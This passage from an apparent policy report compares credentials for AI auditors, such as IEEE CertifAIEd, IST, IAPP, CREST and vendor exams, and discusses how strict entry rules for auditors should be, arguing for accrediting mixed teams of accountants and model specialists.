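- The engineering association IEEE authorises individuals to assess AI under its CertifAIEd scheme. A certificate from IEEE (2024) is valid for two years.
- Britain's Institute of Science and Technology (IST) has a register with three levels, from technician to advanced practitioner. Applicants show technical knowledge, ethical conduct and the ability to apply what they know at work, according to IST (2024).
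- IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance. The British government thought it might teach some of the skills that auditors need, but found no clear route into AI auditing.

Buyers could easily confuse these with credentials for people or firms that merely use AI. Simpson (2026) announced an accreditation from CREST, a cybersecurity body, for security firms that use AI responsibly in their own services. The accreditation doesn't show that a firm can test a client's AI.

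AI companies also certify people in their own products. Google and Amazon, for example, have offered exams for engineers who build machine-learning systems on their cloud services. Employers that already use a service can use these certificates to identify people who know how to work with it. A certificate is much weaker evidence that the holder could find a fault in the product, and the company that writes the syllabus has little reason to teach that skill. If developers gave testing access only to people they had certified, they would be choosing their own examiners, much as the car companies Collins describes reserved repair jobs for graduates of their own courses.

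Requiring an exam and a minimum number of hours doesn't show that certified people do better audits. In 2025 the British government found it difficult to judge the quality of the certificates then available, and none came from an organisation that UKAS had accredited. The hiring experiment by Stephany and colleagues didn't measure how well certified people worked.

Researchers could test an auditing certificate by hiding 20 faults in an AI system and its records, then asking auditors with and without the certificate to examine both. If certified auditors found 14 faults on average and the others found 13, customers would have little reason to pay more for a certified auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That comparison would expose careless work, but auditors who learned from the same manual might agree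 and all miss the same fault.

### Too easy to enter, or too hard

If almost anyone can become an accredited auditor, developers can look for the least demanding one, and careful audit firms can't charge enough to cover the extra work. Akerlof's problem then recurs in the market for auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 could have this result if accreditation bodies let certifiers set low requirements for their own staff.

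The opposite danger is that accountants could win most of the market because they already have the credentials that customers recognise. Only licensed accounting firms can issue the SOC 2 half of the joint certification that Bramwell describes. A group of machine-learning researchers might be very good at finding dangerous abilities in a model and still be unable to bid for the work unless an accounting firm hired them. METR, which carried out one of the first frontier audits, is such a research organisation.

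Long entry requirements could also drive away the best technical people first, as Angrist and Guryan warned about tests for teachers. Someone who understands frontier models can probably earn more at a developer than as a certifier, and may not spend years collecting the audit hours needed to qualify.

Suppose a developer has ten faults in its model and ten in its procedures. A team of accountants finds eight of the faults in the procedures but only two in the model, and a team of model specialists does the reverse. Each team alone finds ten of the 20 faults, but together they find at least 16. If a rule allowed only one of the two professions to certify AI, the certifiers would miss many faults that a mixed team would catch, however strict their exam was.

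It makes more sense to accredit mixed teams for particular kinds of work, and to let people qualify by showing they can do it. The existing schemes do some of this. Singapore limits each firm's accreditation to the tests it has shown it can do, AIUC-1 auditors have to complete a real audit, and ISO lets certifiers combine skills across a team.

Loose entry rules are also easier to correct than strict ones. An overseer can remove a bad auditor, but auditors who have spent years earning a credential will resist any change that lets others in without it. Strict entry rules also do little about dishonesty. Gujarat's pollution auditors were officially certified, but it took back-checks and new pay rules to make them more honest. An AI overseer using back-checks would need people who understand models well enough to repeat an audit, and it would have to compete with auditors and developers for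 the same small group.
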